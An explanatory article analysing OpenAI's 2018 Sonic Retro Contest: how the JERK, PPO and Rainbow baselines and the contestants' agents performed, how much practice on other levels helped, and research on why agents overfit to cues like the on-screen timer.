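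### JERK, an agent that doesn't use the screen

JERK stands for "Just Enough Retained Knowledge". It is a short script with no neural network, and the only information it uses is the reward. It works like this:

1. At the start of an episode, JERK chooses at random between exploring and replaying a stored sequence of button presses. The chance of a replay is 25% plus the share of the million timesteps already used. It is therefore 75% halfway through the run and 100% from timestep 750,000 onwards. The first episode is always exploration, because there is nothing to replay yet.
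2. To explore, JERK holds right for 100 timesteps (just under seven seconds), with a 10% chance of triggering a jump, for which it holds the jump button for four timesteps. If the total reward has not grown over those 100 timesteps, it goes left for 70, jumping now and then, and tries right again. It repeats this until the episode ends.
3. JERK then finds the moment in the episode when the total reward was highest. It stores the button presses up to that moment, together with the reward.
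4. To replay, JERK picks the stored sequence with the highest average reward, repeats it, and presses nothing for the rest of the episode. It then updates that sequence's average with the new result.

JERK uses each sequence's average score because the benchmark delays some actions by a frame. Suppose a sequence earns 3,000 points the first time, but on the replay a late jump drops Sonic into a pit at 1,000. Its average falls to 2,000. If another stored sequence averages 2,400, JERK replays that one next. Over many episodes, it settles on sequences that still work when the timing is slightly off.

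JERK is loosely related to the Brute, which also replayed its best sequences of button presses. The delays were meant to stop this kind of play, but JERK still scored 28% more than PPO. Nichol and colleagues attribute this to JERK's perfect memory and to an exploration strategy designed for Sonic. JERK's programmers told it to run right, which PPO has to learn by trial and error. JERK can also hold right while it jumps, which was not one of the seven button combinations available to PPO. *OpenAI Retro Contest Analysis*, written by a contestant, reports that unmodified JERK also outscored Rainbow in a few runs on the contest's leaderboard levels.

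PPO from scratch was therefore a weak agent on this benchmark, which matters for how much one should make of any improvement on it.

### Joint training

Joint PPO adds a long period of training before the test. Nichol and colleagues ran 188 workers in parallel, four on each of the 47 training levels. After a stretch of play, each worker calculated a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's weights to do better on its own level. The program averaged the 188 gradients and used the result to update one shared network. This gave every level equal weight, so an adjustment that would help on one level but hurt on many others mostly cancelled out.

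This training took hundreds of millions of timesteps to level off. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the network on each test level, using ordinary PPO for the usual million timesteps. Only the initial weights differ from PPO from scratch, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the earlier training.

Even on the training levels, joint PPO's final average score was only 5,084, about half of the maximum. It more or less mastered nine of the 47 levels, scoring over 9,000 on each, but scored under 2,000 on another nine. The low-scoring levels included Labyrinth Zone, Act 2, which has a long detour to the left.

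Joint Rainbow needed a different training setup because of its replay buffers. Nichol and colleagues used 32 graphics cards, each with its own buffer and eight copies of the game, and each copy switched to a new training level at the start of every episode. The cards averaged their gradients, as the PPO workers did. The trained network averaged only 3,152 on the training levels. On Casino Night Zone, Act 1, it scored 2,166, against joint PPO's 9,379. Joint Rainbow had therefore learned much less than joint PPO before the test, and its test results may reflect poor joint training as much as poor transfer.

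The researchers also tried a version of Reptile, a method that trains a network to adapt quickly to new tasks, but it did worse than plain joint training.

### A doubling or a 14% gain?

When it launched the contest, OpenAI emphasized that practice had nearly doubled PPO's performance on the test levels, and took this as evidence that transfer could have a "large and reliable effect". In the technical report, the score slightly more than doubled, from 1,489 without practice to 3,128 with it.

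In the technical report's discussion, Nichol and colleagues wrote that their best transfer results were "not much better than our best results learning from scratch". Joint PPO's score of 3,128 was only 14% above the 2,749 that Rainbow reached with no prior training. By the end of the runs, the lead had shrunk to 6%.

Both comparisons are correct. PPO's score doubled with the algorithm held fixed, so PPO learned something on the training levels that helped on the test levels. But a researcher who wanted the highest score could have got most of it by switching from PPO to Rainbow, without first training for hundreds of millions of timesteps. Rainbow scored about 4,700 points below humans, and joint PPO closed 8% of that gap.

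The word "reliable" also fits PPO better than it fits Rainbow. Joint training raised Rainbow's benchmark score by 8%, or 221 points. Nichol and colleagues give margins of error of 170 points for joint Rainbow and 102 for plain Rainbow, and with three runs of each, a difference of that size could be luck. The two were level by the end of the runs, so any real gain came from better play earlier on and did not last.

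### Level by level

The averages hide large differences between levels.

| Test level | PPO | JERK | Rainbow | Joint Rainbow | Joint PPO | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angel Island, Act 2 | 1,491 | 1,305 | 3,576 | 3,771 | 3,283 | 8,758 |
| Casino Night, Act 2 | 2,518 | 2,231 | 6,045 | 7,878 | 5,410 | 8,662 |
| Flying Battery, Act 2 | 1,106 | 1,385 | 1,658 | 2,110 | 1,513 | 6,022 |
| Green Hill, Act 2 | 2,478 | 3,702 | 6,332 | 6,107 | 8,769 | 8,166 |
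| Hill Top, Act 2 | 2,408 | 1,902 | 2,848 | 2,378 | 4,290 | 8,601 |
| Hydrocity, Act 1 | 623 | 2,613 | 886 | 865 | 1,250 | 7,146 |
| Lava Reef, Act 1 | 886 | 267 | 2,624 | 2,754 | 2,409 | 6,706 |
| Metropolis, Act 3 | 1,008 | 2,624 | 1,178 | 1,341 | 1,410 | 6,005 |
| Scrap Brain, Act 1 | 1,162 | 1,443 | 879 | 984 | 1,635 | 6,414 |
| Spring Yard, Act 1 | 564 | 839 | 1,788 | 2,661 | 2,993 | 6,744 |
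| Star Light, Act 3 | 2,134 | 2,634 | 2,422 | 1,814 | 1,445 | 8,597 |

Joint PPO beat plain PPO on 10 of the 11 levels, so the doubling doesn't depend on just one or two of them. But it beat Rainbow on only six levels and lost on five, and more than half of its net advantage over Rainbow comes from Green Hill. Without that level, its lead falls from 14% to 7%.

With so few levels and such uneven results, a different set of 11 might easily have given a different margin. But OpenAI later ran the same baselines on the 11 levels of the contest's final, and joint PPO led Rainbow there by 16%. A modest lead on two separate sets of levels is unlikely to be an accident of which levels the researchers drew.

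Green Hill, Act 2 is the only level where any algorithm beat the human average. Joint PPO had trained on the zone's other two acts and had almost mastered Act 3, scoring 9,879 points. On Act 2 it averaged 8,769 over the whole run and 8,921 at the end, so it played well there almost from the start.

However, doing well on one act did not guarantee a good score on another act in the same zone. Joint PPO scored 9,668 on Angel Island, Act 1, but reached only 4,375 on Act 2 by the end of fine-tuning. The result was worse in Star Light, where joint PPO scored 6,364 and 8,336 on the two training acts but averaged 1,445 on Act 3, about a third less than plain PPO. The earlier training had made the agent worse at first, but by the end of the runs it averaged 2,637 on this level, slightly more than plain PPO's 2,519.

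JERK had the highest score of any algorithm on three levels: Hydrocity, Metropolis and Star Light. Its advantage was clearest on Hydrocity, where it ended on 3,896 points, while Rainbow and joint Rainbow both ended on 867.2. Their scores didn't vary between runs, which suggests that Sonic was getting stuck at the same place every time, less than a tenth of the way through the level. JERK's rule of going left whenever it stops making progress may have got Sonic past the obstacle, since the modified reward allowed the Rainbow agents to turn back but gave them no reason to.

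The two algorithms with joint training each scored highest on four of the other eight levels. Rainbow and PPO trained from scratch didn't score highest on any level. This is the strongest evidence for transfer in the data, although joint training had two chances to come top on each level, and neither jointly trained algorithm led consistently.

### When more practice stopped helping

Nichol and colleagues also measured joint PPO's performance at intervals during pretraining: its score on the training levels, its zero-shot score on the test levels, and its score on the test levels after fine-tuning.

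The zero-shot score rose for the first few million timesteps and then hardly improved. The score after fine-tuning kept rising until about 50 million timesteps. After that, the agent kept improving on the training levels but not on the test levels. Fifty million timesteps is more than 900 hours of play, or about a million timesteps for each training level.

For most of those 50 million timesteps, training made the network a better starting point for learning a new level without much improving how it played one before practicing on it. An experimenter who looked only at these zero-shot scores would have stopped training far too early. The difference is also a reason to specify which kind of "generalization" improved.

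Nichol and colleagues suggested treating the 50-million mark as the point where the model starts to overfit. They describe test performance as levelling off there, so the extra training didn't help, but they don't report that it did harm. They sampled the fine-tuning scores only periodically, so the turning point is approximate. Longer joint training on the same 47 levels was not going to close the gap to human players.

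### The researchers' doubts about the benchmark

Nichol and colleagues thought the results left plenty of room for improvement. Their suggestions included rewarding agents for exploring, altering the training images to make the data more varied, learning better visual features from the training levels, and using other network designs.

They also listed four possible weaknesses of the benchmark. A million timesteps might be enough to make transfer unnecessary, and an algorithm that memorizes a level quickly might not be good at other tasks. Tricks specific to Sonic might outperform general methods of transfer, and ways of exploring that work in Sonic might not work elsewhere.

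The researchers left these possibilities for further work to settle, but JERK already gave some support to three of them. It is specific to Sonic, it explores by a rule that would be useless in a game where the goal isn't on the right, and it plays from memory. It still beat PPO trained from scratch, a general learning algorithm, on seven of the 11 levels. But its average score was well below those of the practised agents, so on these results a Sonic-specific trick was a poor way to win the contest. JERK was very simple, though, and OpenAI had just invited the public to look for better tricks.

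## What did the contestants achieve, and how much of it was transfer?

Dharmaraja, a six-member team from Nanjing University and the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, won OpenAI's contest with an agent that had practised on other Sonic levels. It scored 4,692 out of a possible 10,000. The runner-up, a team called mistake, scored 4,446 with an agent that learned each test level from scratch. The gap is only about 5%, and it doesn't measure the effect of transfer alone, because the teams also used different algorithms and tuned them differently.

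### The final scores

According to OpenAI, 923 teams registered and 229 submitted an agent. OpenAI published the top five scores from the final, along with scores for three of its own baselines.

| Entry | Algorithm | Practice on other levels | Final score | Lead over plain Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dharmaraja | PPO | yes | 4,692 | 1,194 |
| 2. mistake | Rainbow | no | 4,446 | 948 |
| 3. aborg | PPO | yes | 4,430 | 932 |
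| 4. whatever | not published | not published | 4,274 | 776 |
| 5. Students of Plato | Rainbow | apparently none | 4,269 | 771 |
| OpenAI's joint PPO | PPO | yes | 4,070 | 572 |
| OpenAI's joint Rainbow | Rainbow | yes | 3,843 | 345 |
| OpenAI's plain Rainbow | Rainbow | no | 3,498 | – |

OpenAI did not describe the fifth-placed agent, so its entry in the table relies on *OpenAI Retro Contest Analysis*, which reports that the team, Students of Plato, reached second place on the public leaderboard only by tuning Rainbow's settings. If the team kept that approach for the final, at least two of the top five used no practice, and both beat OpenAI's joint PPO.

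These scores aren't comparable with the 7,438 points that people averaged in OpenAI's technical report, because those people played the benchmark's 11 test levels, which were harder for the agents than the levels in the final. Joint PPO scored 3,128 on the benchmark and 4,070 in the final, and Rainbow's score rose by a similar proportion. Dharmaraja beat joint PPO by 15% in the final. With the same lead on the benchmark, it would have scored about 3,600, roughly half the human average.

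### What the top three teams changed

Dharmaraja started from joint PPO and made three changes. It used colour images instead of greyscale, added a few more button combinations, and gave the agent extra reward for reaching new places. It recognised new places by reducing each screen to a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little between images that look alike. The extra reward gave the agent a reason to turn back at a dead end, whereas the modified reward in OpenAI's baselines only removed the penalty for doing so.

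The team also tried YOLO, a program that locates objects in images, DeepMimic, a method that trains simulated characters to imitate recorded movements, and some ideas specific to Sonic, but none of these helped. Alibaba Cloud Developer's *How We Won OpenAI’s Retro Contest*, a condensed version of the team's own account, says that YOLO was too slow to use during play. It also reports that the jointly trained network averaged about 5,500 points on the training levels, and that further work with DeepMimic and other methods raised this to about 7,300. The team submitted the earlier network anyway because it feared that the refined one would be unstable on unfamiliar levels, so the contest didn't test whether the extra 1,800 points would have carried over to those levels.

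Alexandre Borghi, a research engineer who entered alone as aborg, also used joint PPO. He added practice levels from the Sonic games for the Game Boy Advance and the Master System, and changed the network's design. He then optimized the fine-tuning stage for speed. Borghi had noticed that his agent sometimes got worse during its first 150,000 timesteps on a new level, so he adjusted the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network's weights. Those timesteps are 15% of the allowance, and an agent with practice should have its biggest advantage during them.

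Borghi had no success with other optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights) or with MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for image recognition. He also found that colour images didn't help, although Dharmaraja listed colour among its improvements. The two agents differed in too many other ways for us to tell from their scores which team was right about colour.

The members of mistake, Peng Xu and Qiaoling Zhong, were second-year graduate students at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. They kept the Rainbow baseline and changed three things about it:

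- **The number of steps of real reward.** Counting more steps before relying on an estimate tells the network sooner which actions led to a reward, but it also brings in more of the luck of those steps. The team found a better number than the one in the baseline.
- **How often the network's targets change.** Rainbow takes the estimate from an older copy of its network, so that the target doesn't shift with every update. The team refreshed this copy more often, which lets new discoveries affect the targets sooner.
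- **The size of the network.** An extra layer for processing images made learning slower in real time but improved the results.

Xu and Zhong tried joint training too, and it lowered their score.

### Practice compared with tuning

The final scores allow several comparisons, and most of them change more than one thing at a time.

| Comparison | Difference in points | How the agents differ |
|---|---|---|
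| Dharmaraja and mistake | 246 | Practice, algorithm, tuning |
| mistake and plain Rainbow | 948 | Two settings and an extra layer |
| Dharmaraja and joint PPO | 622 | Colour, buttons, reward for new places |
| Joint PPO and plain Rainbow | 572 | Practice, algorithm |
| Joint Rainbow and plain Rainbow | 345 | Practice |

Only the last row isolates the effect of practice, which raised Rainbow's score by 10%. Xu and Zhong's changes raised it by 27% with no practice. Their gain of 948 points was also larger than joint PPO's 572-point lead over plain Rainbow, even though joint PPO had trained for hundreds of millions of timesteps before the test. That lead understates how much practice helped PPO, which was much weaker than Rainbow when both started from scratch.

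OpenAI did not publish a score for plain PPO in the final, so the effect of practice on PPO there is uncertain. On the benchmark, plain PPO scored 54% as much as Rainbow. If the ratio were the same in the final, plain PPO would have scored about 1,900, and practice would have more than doubled its score. Dharmaraja's agent therefore probably depended heavily on its practice. But a team that tuned Rainbow well could get within about 5% of the winner with no practice.

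OpenAI's plots of the agents' scores over time show that the advantage of practice came early. Dharmaraja and aborg began the test levels with similar scores, while mistake began much lower but finished 16 points above aborg. The final scores are probably averages over the whole run, in which case mistake's agent must have overtaken aborg's partway through and stayed ahead long enough to make up for its poor start.

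The best entry trained from scratch hit the 12-hour limit before completing its million timesteps, because the extra layer made the agent slower. Agents tend to play best late in a run, so the missing timesteps probably lowered its average. On a faster machine, it might have come closer to the winner, or even passed it.

### Felix Yu's experiments

Felix Yu, an entrepreneur in Hong Kong, came fifth on the public leaderboard and won third prize in OpenAI's separate category for write-ups. He submitted PPO both with and without practice, so his experiments partly make up for the missing PPO score.

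Plain PPO scored about 3,200 on the leaderboard's five levels. Yu then trained one network jointly on 47 Sonic levels, using a home computer with one graphics card, and fine-tuned it on each test level. This raised his score to just over 4,000. The gain of at least 25% was much smaller than the doubling in OpenAI's technical report, perhaps partly because Yu's plain PPO was stronger to begin with. He measured about 2,500 points for it on the benchmark's own test levels, against the 1,489 that Nichol and colleagues reported. Yu may have calculated his average differently, but if the two figures are comparable, much of the reported doubling reflects how weak OpenAI's plain PPO was.

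Yu also checked how much pretraining was useful. He saved the network at eight points between 2 million and 200 million timesteps and fine-tuned each copy on held-out levels. Results on those levels stopped improving after about 20 million timesteps of pretraining, although the network kept getting better at its training levels. OpenAI had put the turning point at about 50 million, but both figures are rough because the copies were tested only at intervals. For the contest, Yu used a network from around 30 million timesteps.

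During fine-tuning, Yu used the modified reward that doesn't penalize an agent for going back to the left. During joint training, however, he got better results with the penalty left in. He guessed that detours are specific to each level, so learning them on one level only confuses an agent on another.

His largest gain came a few days before the deadline. Levels in the same zone look alike, and Yu reasoned that an agent would learn faster if its most recent practice had been in similar surroundings. His method worked as follows:

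1. He took the jointly trained network and made 27 copies, one for each zone in the training set.
2. He trained each copy for another million timesteps on the levels of its own zone. He kept this stage short so that the copy would not overfit or lose what it had learned elsewhere.
3. He separately trained an image classifier to tell which zone a screen came from. It was right more than 99% of the time on screens he had kept aside.
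4. On a test level, the program sampled some screens, let the classifier vote on the most similar zone, and fine-tuned the matching copy with PPO.

Yu's leaderboard score rose to about 5,500, 70% more than plain PPO had achieved. This is the best evidence from the contest that practice could help a lot if the agent used the right part of it. But Yu had time for very little testing, so the score may be partly luck. After the contest, he also realized that Rainbow, with two of its settings changed, could reach about 6,000 on the same leaderboard without any practice.

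Joint training cut the score of Yu's own Rainbow agent from about 4,000 to about 2,000. Yu suspected that the replay buffer was the cause, because a trained agent makes few beginner's mistakes, fills the buffer with successful play, and then learns from too narrow a range of situations. When he made the agent take more random actions, the score recovered considerably but stayed below that of Rainbow without joint training. His joint training was also brief, at 2 million timesteps in total, or about 47 minutes of play on each of the 47 levels.

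Yu and mistake both found that joint training hurt Rainbow, whereas OpenAI, using 32 graphics cards, measured a 10% gain from it in the final. The benefit of joint training therefore seems to have depended on how it was done, and perhaps on having more computing power than most contestants could afford.

### Luck and the leaderboard

Yu sometimes submitted the same agent more than once, and its score varied by as much as 1,000 points in either direction. He attributed this to exploration. If the agent happens to get past a difficult obstacle early in the run, it learns from that success and scores well. Otherwise it may settle on a route that leads nowhere.

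Variation on this scale matters because the winner led by 246 points. Suppose 1,000 points is two standard deviations, so that a leaderboard score has a standard deviation of 500. A leaderboard score averages five runs, one on each level, while a final score averages 33 runs, three on each of 11 levels. If luck affected each run equally in both, a final score would have a standard deviation of about 195 points, and the difference between two teams' scores would have a standard deviation of about 275. On that estimate, two equally good agents would often finish at least 246 points apart.

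Nichol and colleagues measured much less variation, with margins of error of 117 points for joint PPO and 102 for Rainbow. If these are standard deviations between runs over all 11 levels, two equally good agents would typically differ by only about 90 points after averaging three runs, and a gap of 246 would be hard to explain by luck. Dharmaraja had also led the leaderboard, on different levels, so it probably had the best agent. The order of the teams below it is less certain, because on either estimate luck could easily explain the 16 points between second and third place and the five between fourth and fifth.

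Leaderboard scores were much higher than those in the final. The contestant wassname, in *world-models-sonic-pytorch*, put the best at about 6,000 and the median at about 4,000, and Yu remembered a top score of around 6,400. Dharmaraja won the final with 4,692. The basic methods lost much less, which suggests that harder levels don't explain the drop. Plain Rainbow went from roughly 4,000 in Yu's tests to 3,498 in the final. Joint PPO scored just over 4,000 for Yu on the leaderboard, and OpenAI's version scored 4,070 in the final.

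The comparison is rough because it uses different people's versions of the same methods, but it suggests that the leading teams lost some of their advantage when the levels changed. Part of that advantage probably came from settings that happened to suit the five leaderboard levels, or from lucky runs.

### World models and a script

Some contestants tried less familiar methods. Dylan Djian, a student in Paris, won first prize for his write-up, *World Models applied to Sonic* (2018). In his agent, one network compressed each screen into 200 numbers, and a second learned to predict how those numbers would change after each action. A small controller then chose the buttons, using the compressed screen and the second network's memory of what had happened so far. Other researchers had used this design successfully in a car-racing game.

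Djian's agent scored about 1,800 on the leaderboard. It had practised on many Sonic levels but learned little during the test. The program tried different controllers and kept using the first one that scored more than 2,000 points. Djian ran out of time after about 80 rounds of improving his controller, compared with more than 1,000 in the car-racing work. To save time, he also cut attempts short when Sonic stopped making progress, which discouraged the controller from exploring to the left.

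The contestant wassname combined a similar design with PPO and scored 2,337, in about 149th place, after rewriting the program and trying many variations. The contestant thought an agent could score as much by running right and jumping occasionally. The agent was rewarded partly for finding screens from which its networks could still learn, so it stood in one place until they had nothing left to learn there, then moved a little further and stopped again. Yu also tried a curiosity reward, without noticeable benefit. Dharmaraja's simpler reward for new places depended only on whether a screen looked new, so standing still earned nothing.

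JERK, a scripted OpenAI baseline with no neural network, did much better than these agents. It ignores the screen and replays its most successful button presses. In *OpenAI Retro Contest Analysis*, Ed Chen reports that the original version's best leaderboard score was 3,815, and that doubling its jump setting from four timesteps to eight raised the best score to 4,069.

Chen then noticed that JERK stood still once it had replayed a stored sequence, often with plenty of time left. When he made it keep running right, his best score rose to 4,308. It rose to 4,371 when he let JERK follow its usual exploration rule at that point, including going left when stuck.

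Each of these scores is the best of a few runs, so they overstate the script's performance, and the total gain of 556 points is within the variation that Yu observed. Chen's 4,371 is also a leaderboard score, so it doesn't show how JERK would have done against mistake's 4,446 in the final. But the median entry on that leaderboard scored only about 4,000, so a typical contestant's agent did no better than a script that had no prior training and didn't use the game's screen images.

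### OpenAI's verdict and the second round

OpenAI was pleased that general learning algorithms had won rather than "competition-specific hacks", and concluded that "one can't cheat through this problem". The results partly support this, since Chen's script remained more than 1,500 points behind the leaders and the Sonic-specific ideas that Dharmaraja tried did not work. But a general algorithm can also be specialised through its settings. Xu and Zhong chose settings for Sonic levels and a limit of a million timesteps, and the contest did not test whether those settings would help in another game.

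OpenAI was also surprised that some of the top entries were just tuned versions of its own baselines, and took this as a sign of how much settings matter, especially for Rainbow. It had meant the contest as an alternative to tests that favour algorithms with many settings to adjust, yet one of those algorithms came second.

In June 2018, OpenAI thought the results showed that the Sonic benchmark was a good problem for researchers to concentrate on. A later OpenAI paper, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), was less favorable, saying that agents had struggled to generalize from the few training levels available and that progress had been hard to measure. Christopher Hesse and John Schulman, two of the four researchers who wrote it, had helped to run the contest.

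OpenAI had planned another round "in a few months" and hoped that some of the more unusual methods would succeed once people had time to develop them. It does not appear to have held one, since the only update on the launch page is about the results of the first round. OpenAI later worked with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, on a contest at the 2020 NeurIPS conference. According to Amazon Web Services, which sponsored it, that contest used OpenAI's Procgen Benchmark, a set of 16 new games with levels generated by a program.

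## Why did practice on other levels help so little?

An agent can practise on 47 Sonic levels and still struggle on a new one for several reasons. It may have learned to rely on cues that don't help on the new level, or it may not have learned its practice levels well. Fine-tuning may erase useful skills before the agent uses them. And the best strategy for a familiar level can work badly on an unfamiliar one. The Sonic experiments provide direct evidence for the first two explanations, while the evidence for the other two comes mostly from other tasks.

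### Steering by the clock

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on the benchmark's 47 training levels until they reached 5,000 points, then looked at which parts of the screen the policies used. They made saliency maps with a method from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. A program blurs one small patch of the screen and measures how much the network's output changes:

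$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

Here $I$ is the original picture, $I'$ is the picture with the blurred patch, and $\pi_u$ is the network's list of raw scores for the possible actions. A large $S$ means the patch matters to the agent. Repeating this across the screen produces the map.

On Sonic, the maps highlighted the timer in the top left corner and background objects such as clouds. These don't affect what Sonic should do, but they are correlated with progress. If an agent plays a level in much the same way each time, the clock might show 0:12 whenever Sonic reaches a certain pit, and "jump at 0:12" then works about as well as "jump at the pit". The background scrolls as Sonic runs, so it also indicates his position. On a new level the pits are in other places, so the timings and background positions the agent learned no longer match them.

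The maps alone would be weak evidence. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps and found further experimental evidence for only three. They also changed the score displayed in *Amidar*, an Atari maze game. Some changes made the agent play worse, but the maps stayed much the same.

In one of two experiments to back up their maps, Song and colleagues hid everything except the scoreboard, and the agent still reached 5,000 points in training. OpenAI's joint PPO averaged about the same on the training levels with the whole screen visible. An agent could therefore do about as well on familiar levels without seeing Sonic, the ground or the enemies.

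In the other, they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, then tested the policies on the 11 unseen levels without fine-tuning.

| Network | Test reward, scoreboard visible | Test reward, scoreboard hidden | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN (the small network from DQN) | 1,052 | 1,141 | 8% |
| IMPALA (a deeper network) | 1,130 | 1,250 | 11% |

The gains are small but probably real, since the standard deviation between runs was 40 points. They can't be compared directly with the 5,000 points from training, because Song and colleagues divided the test levels into separate starting positions, which probably left less distance to cover. If this halved the available reward, an agent that played new levels as well as old ones would have scored about 2,500, and hiding the scoreboard would have closed less than a tenth of the gap. Most of the gap must have had other causes,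 possibly including the background, which remained visible.

### Common features and level-specific ones

Song and colleagues call this problem observational overfitting. In their model, the picture that an agent sees on level $\theta$ is

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

where $s$ is the true state of the game, such as the positions of Sonic and the enemies. The function $f$ turns the state into features that mean the same thing on every level, $g_\theta$ turns it into features peculiar to level $\theta$, and $h$ combines the two into one picture. The clock belongs with $g_\theta$. Its digits look the same everywhere, but the place that corresponds to 0:12 differs from level to level.

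The model also allows a formal definition of the generalization gap. Let $R_\theta(\pi)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns per episode on level $\theta$. If the training levels $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ are a random sample from a larger population $\Theta$, the gap is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\theta_i}(\pi) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Theta}\big[R_\theta(\pi)\big]$$

The second term is an average over every level in the population, so researchers have to estimate it from held-out levels. Sonic has only 11 of these, so the estimate is rough.

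A small example shows why training doesn't stop an agent from relying on misleading features. Suppose the right action is a number $x$. The common features show $x$ directly, and on the one training level the level-specific features also show $x$. An agent that gives weight $\alpha$ to the common features and $1-\alpha$ to the level-specific ones outputs $\alpha x + (1-\alpha)x = x$, which is correct for any $\alpha$. The training reward is therefore the same for every $\alpha$. On a new level, the level-specific features might show $-x$. An agent with $\alpha = 0.5$ then outputs 0, and only an agent with $\alpha = 1$ is still correct. For a simple control problem of this kind, Song and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent from random initial weights must leave a gap between training and test performance.

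Larger networks memorized less in a test by Song and colleagues, even though they have more room to memorize. The test showed networks only the level-specific features of a simulated control task. NatureCNN could memorize 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA could memorize two but not five, and a larger version of IMPALA could not memorize even two. Of these three networks, the ones that memorized less generalized better in CoinRun, a platform game with program-made levels. A network's design can therefore discourage memorization, and on Sonic, switching from NatureCNN to IMPALA gained 78 points, nearly as much as hiding the scoreboard.

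### Later tests of the wrong-cue explanation

The clearest later test, in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024), used the Atari game *Pong*. The researchers removed all randomness from the game and added a bar at the top of the screen that counted frames. They then started the game from new positions without advancing the counter. The table shows each agent's shortfall on a scale from 0 to 1. The training figure compares the agent with the best play, and the test figure compares it with an agent trained on the new positions.

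| What the agent could see | Shortfall in training | Shortfall from new positions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the frame counter | 0.023 | 0.954 |
| The game and the counter | 0.001 | 0.655 |
| The game without the counter | 0.001 | 0.001 |

(The last two agents also saw some decorative images, which did not change in this test.) The second agent could see the ball and paddles the whole time and still failed, so a misleading cue can badly hurt performance even when the right one is available. The effect was unsurprisingly much larger than on Sonic. The counter in this *Pong* predicted the right action perfectly, but in Sonic the right action at a given clock time can differ across the 47 levels, and the benchmark randomly delays some actions.

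Hüyük and colleagues also located the fault within the network by keeping the layers that extract features from the picture and retraining only the layers that choose actions. For the agent that saw both the game and the counter, this removed almost all of the shortfall, so its features still contained the information it needed. An agent with this fault would play badly on a new level at first, then improve quickly with fine-tuning. Joint PPO behaved somewhat like this on Sonic, where longer pretraining raised its scores after fine-tuning but hardly changed its zero-shot score.

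If one bad cue is removed, the agent may start relying on another. In a maze experiment, Hüyük and colleagues limited how many features the network could pass on, to stop it from using irrelevant details. The agent then relied on the colour of a door, which had indicated the door's location in training, and did no better overall. On Sonic, an agent without the scoreboard could have used the scrolling background instead.

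*Breaking Habits* (2025) discusses a related problem called policy confounding, in which an agent's own behaviour creates the misleading correlation. Sonic's clock is an example, because it predicts the agent's position only while the agent keeps its usual pace. After a delay, the clock could mislead the agent even on a level it has practised.

Removing misleading inputs works well when researchers know which ones they are. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test on a pole-balancing task with four useful inputs and eight misleading ones. PPO learned to use all twelve and did worse when the eight turned to noise, while a version limited to the useful four generalized. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) also reports that using fewer inputs together with a simpler network improved generalization in the grid world Karel.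 The misleading parts of a screen image are much harder to identify, and hiding them can slow learning. When *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masked such features in Atari games, DQN scored almost nothing within a million steps, the same limit as in the Sonic benchmark.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises another possibility, that far longer training would make agents less dependent on the features that stand out most. Joint PPO's results don't support this, since its test performance stopped improving after about 50 million timesteps of a much longer run.

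The problem also occurs outside games. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents to answer factual questions by searching the web and maths questions by running code. The factual questions always came with a particular formatting cue. When the researchers added that cue to a maths question, the agents searched the web.

### Levels the agents never learned

The agents also did badly on the levels they had practised. Wrong cues can't explain that, so overfitting was not their only problem. Joint PPO averaged 5,084 points on those levels and passed 9,000 on only nine of the 47. Joint Rainbow averaged 3,152 and passed 9,000 on three.

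Nichol and colleagues' scores for each level suggest that the agents often got stuck at particular obstacles. On Marble Zone, Act 2, joint PPO ended training at 1,621 points and joint Rainbow at 1,616, about 18% of the way through the level. The two algorithms learn in very different ways, so scores this close probably mean that both failed at the same spot. On Scrap Brain Zone, Act 2, two separate runs of joint PPO finished within a few points of 1,404. This looks like a failure of exploration, because an agent that never gets past an obstacle never receives the reward that would teach it how.

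A rough estimate of the effect of poor transfer assumes that the training and test levels are equally hard. If joint PPO had played the test levels from the first attempt as well as it played its training levels, its benchmark score would have been 5,084 instead of 3,128. It would have beaten Rainbow by 85% instead of 14%, but it would still have been 2,354 points below the human average of 7,438. On this estimate, poor transfer is the main reason practice helped so little, while poor learning on the training levels accounts for slightly more than half of the gap between joint PPO and people.

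The two problems may also be connected, since an agent can't transfer a skill it never acquired. As a check, the table below groups the 11 test levels by how well joint PPO had learned the other acts in the same zone. The first row covers the five zones where it averaged over 5,000 points on those acts, and the second row covers the other six. The test scores are from the end of each run.

| Zones | Joint PPO on the training acts | PPO from scratch on the test act | Joint PPO on the test act | Rainbow from scratch on the test act |
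|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five learned well | 8,170 | 2,092 | 5,348 | 5,407 |
| Six learned poorly | 2,986 | 1,474 | 2,742 | 2,289 |

Practice added about 3,260 points to PPO's score in the zones it had learned well and about 1,270 in the others. This fits the idea that the agent had less to transfer from the second group. But those zones may simply be harder, since Rainbow, which had no practice, also did much worse there. PPO's overall lead over Rainbow was small partly because practice helped PPO most on levels that Rainbow could learn from scratch within the million timesteps.

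### What fine-tuning can erase

Agents that had practised on other levels kept learning on the test level, which can destroy skills as well as build them. A network uses the same weights in every situation, so an update that improves play in one part of a task may worsen it in another. Early in fine-tuning, the agent mostly sees the beginning of the new task, and it may lose skills it needs later on before it gets far enough to use them.

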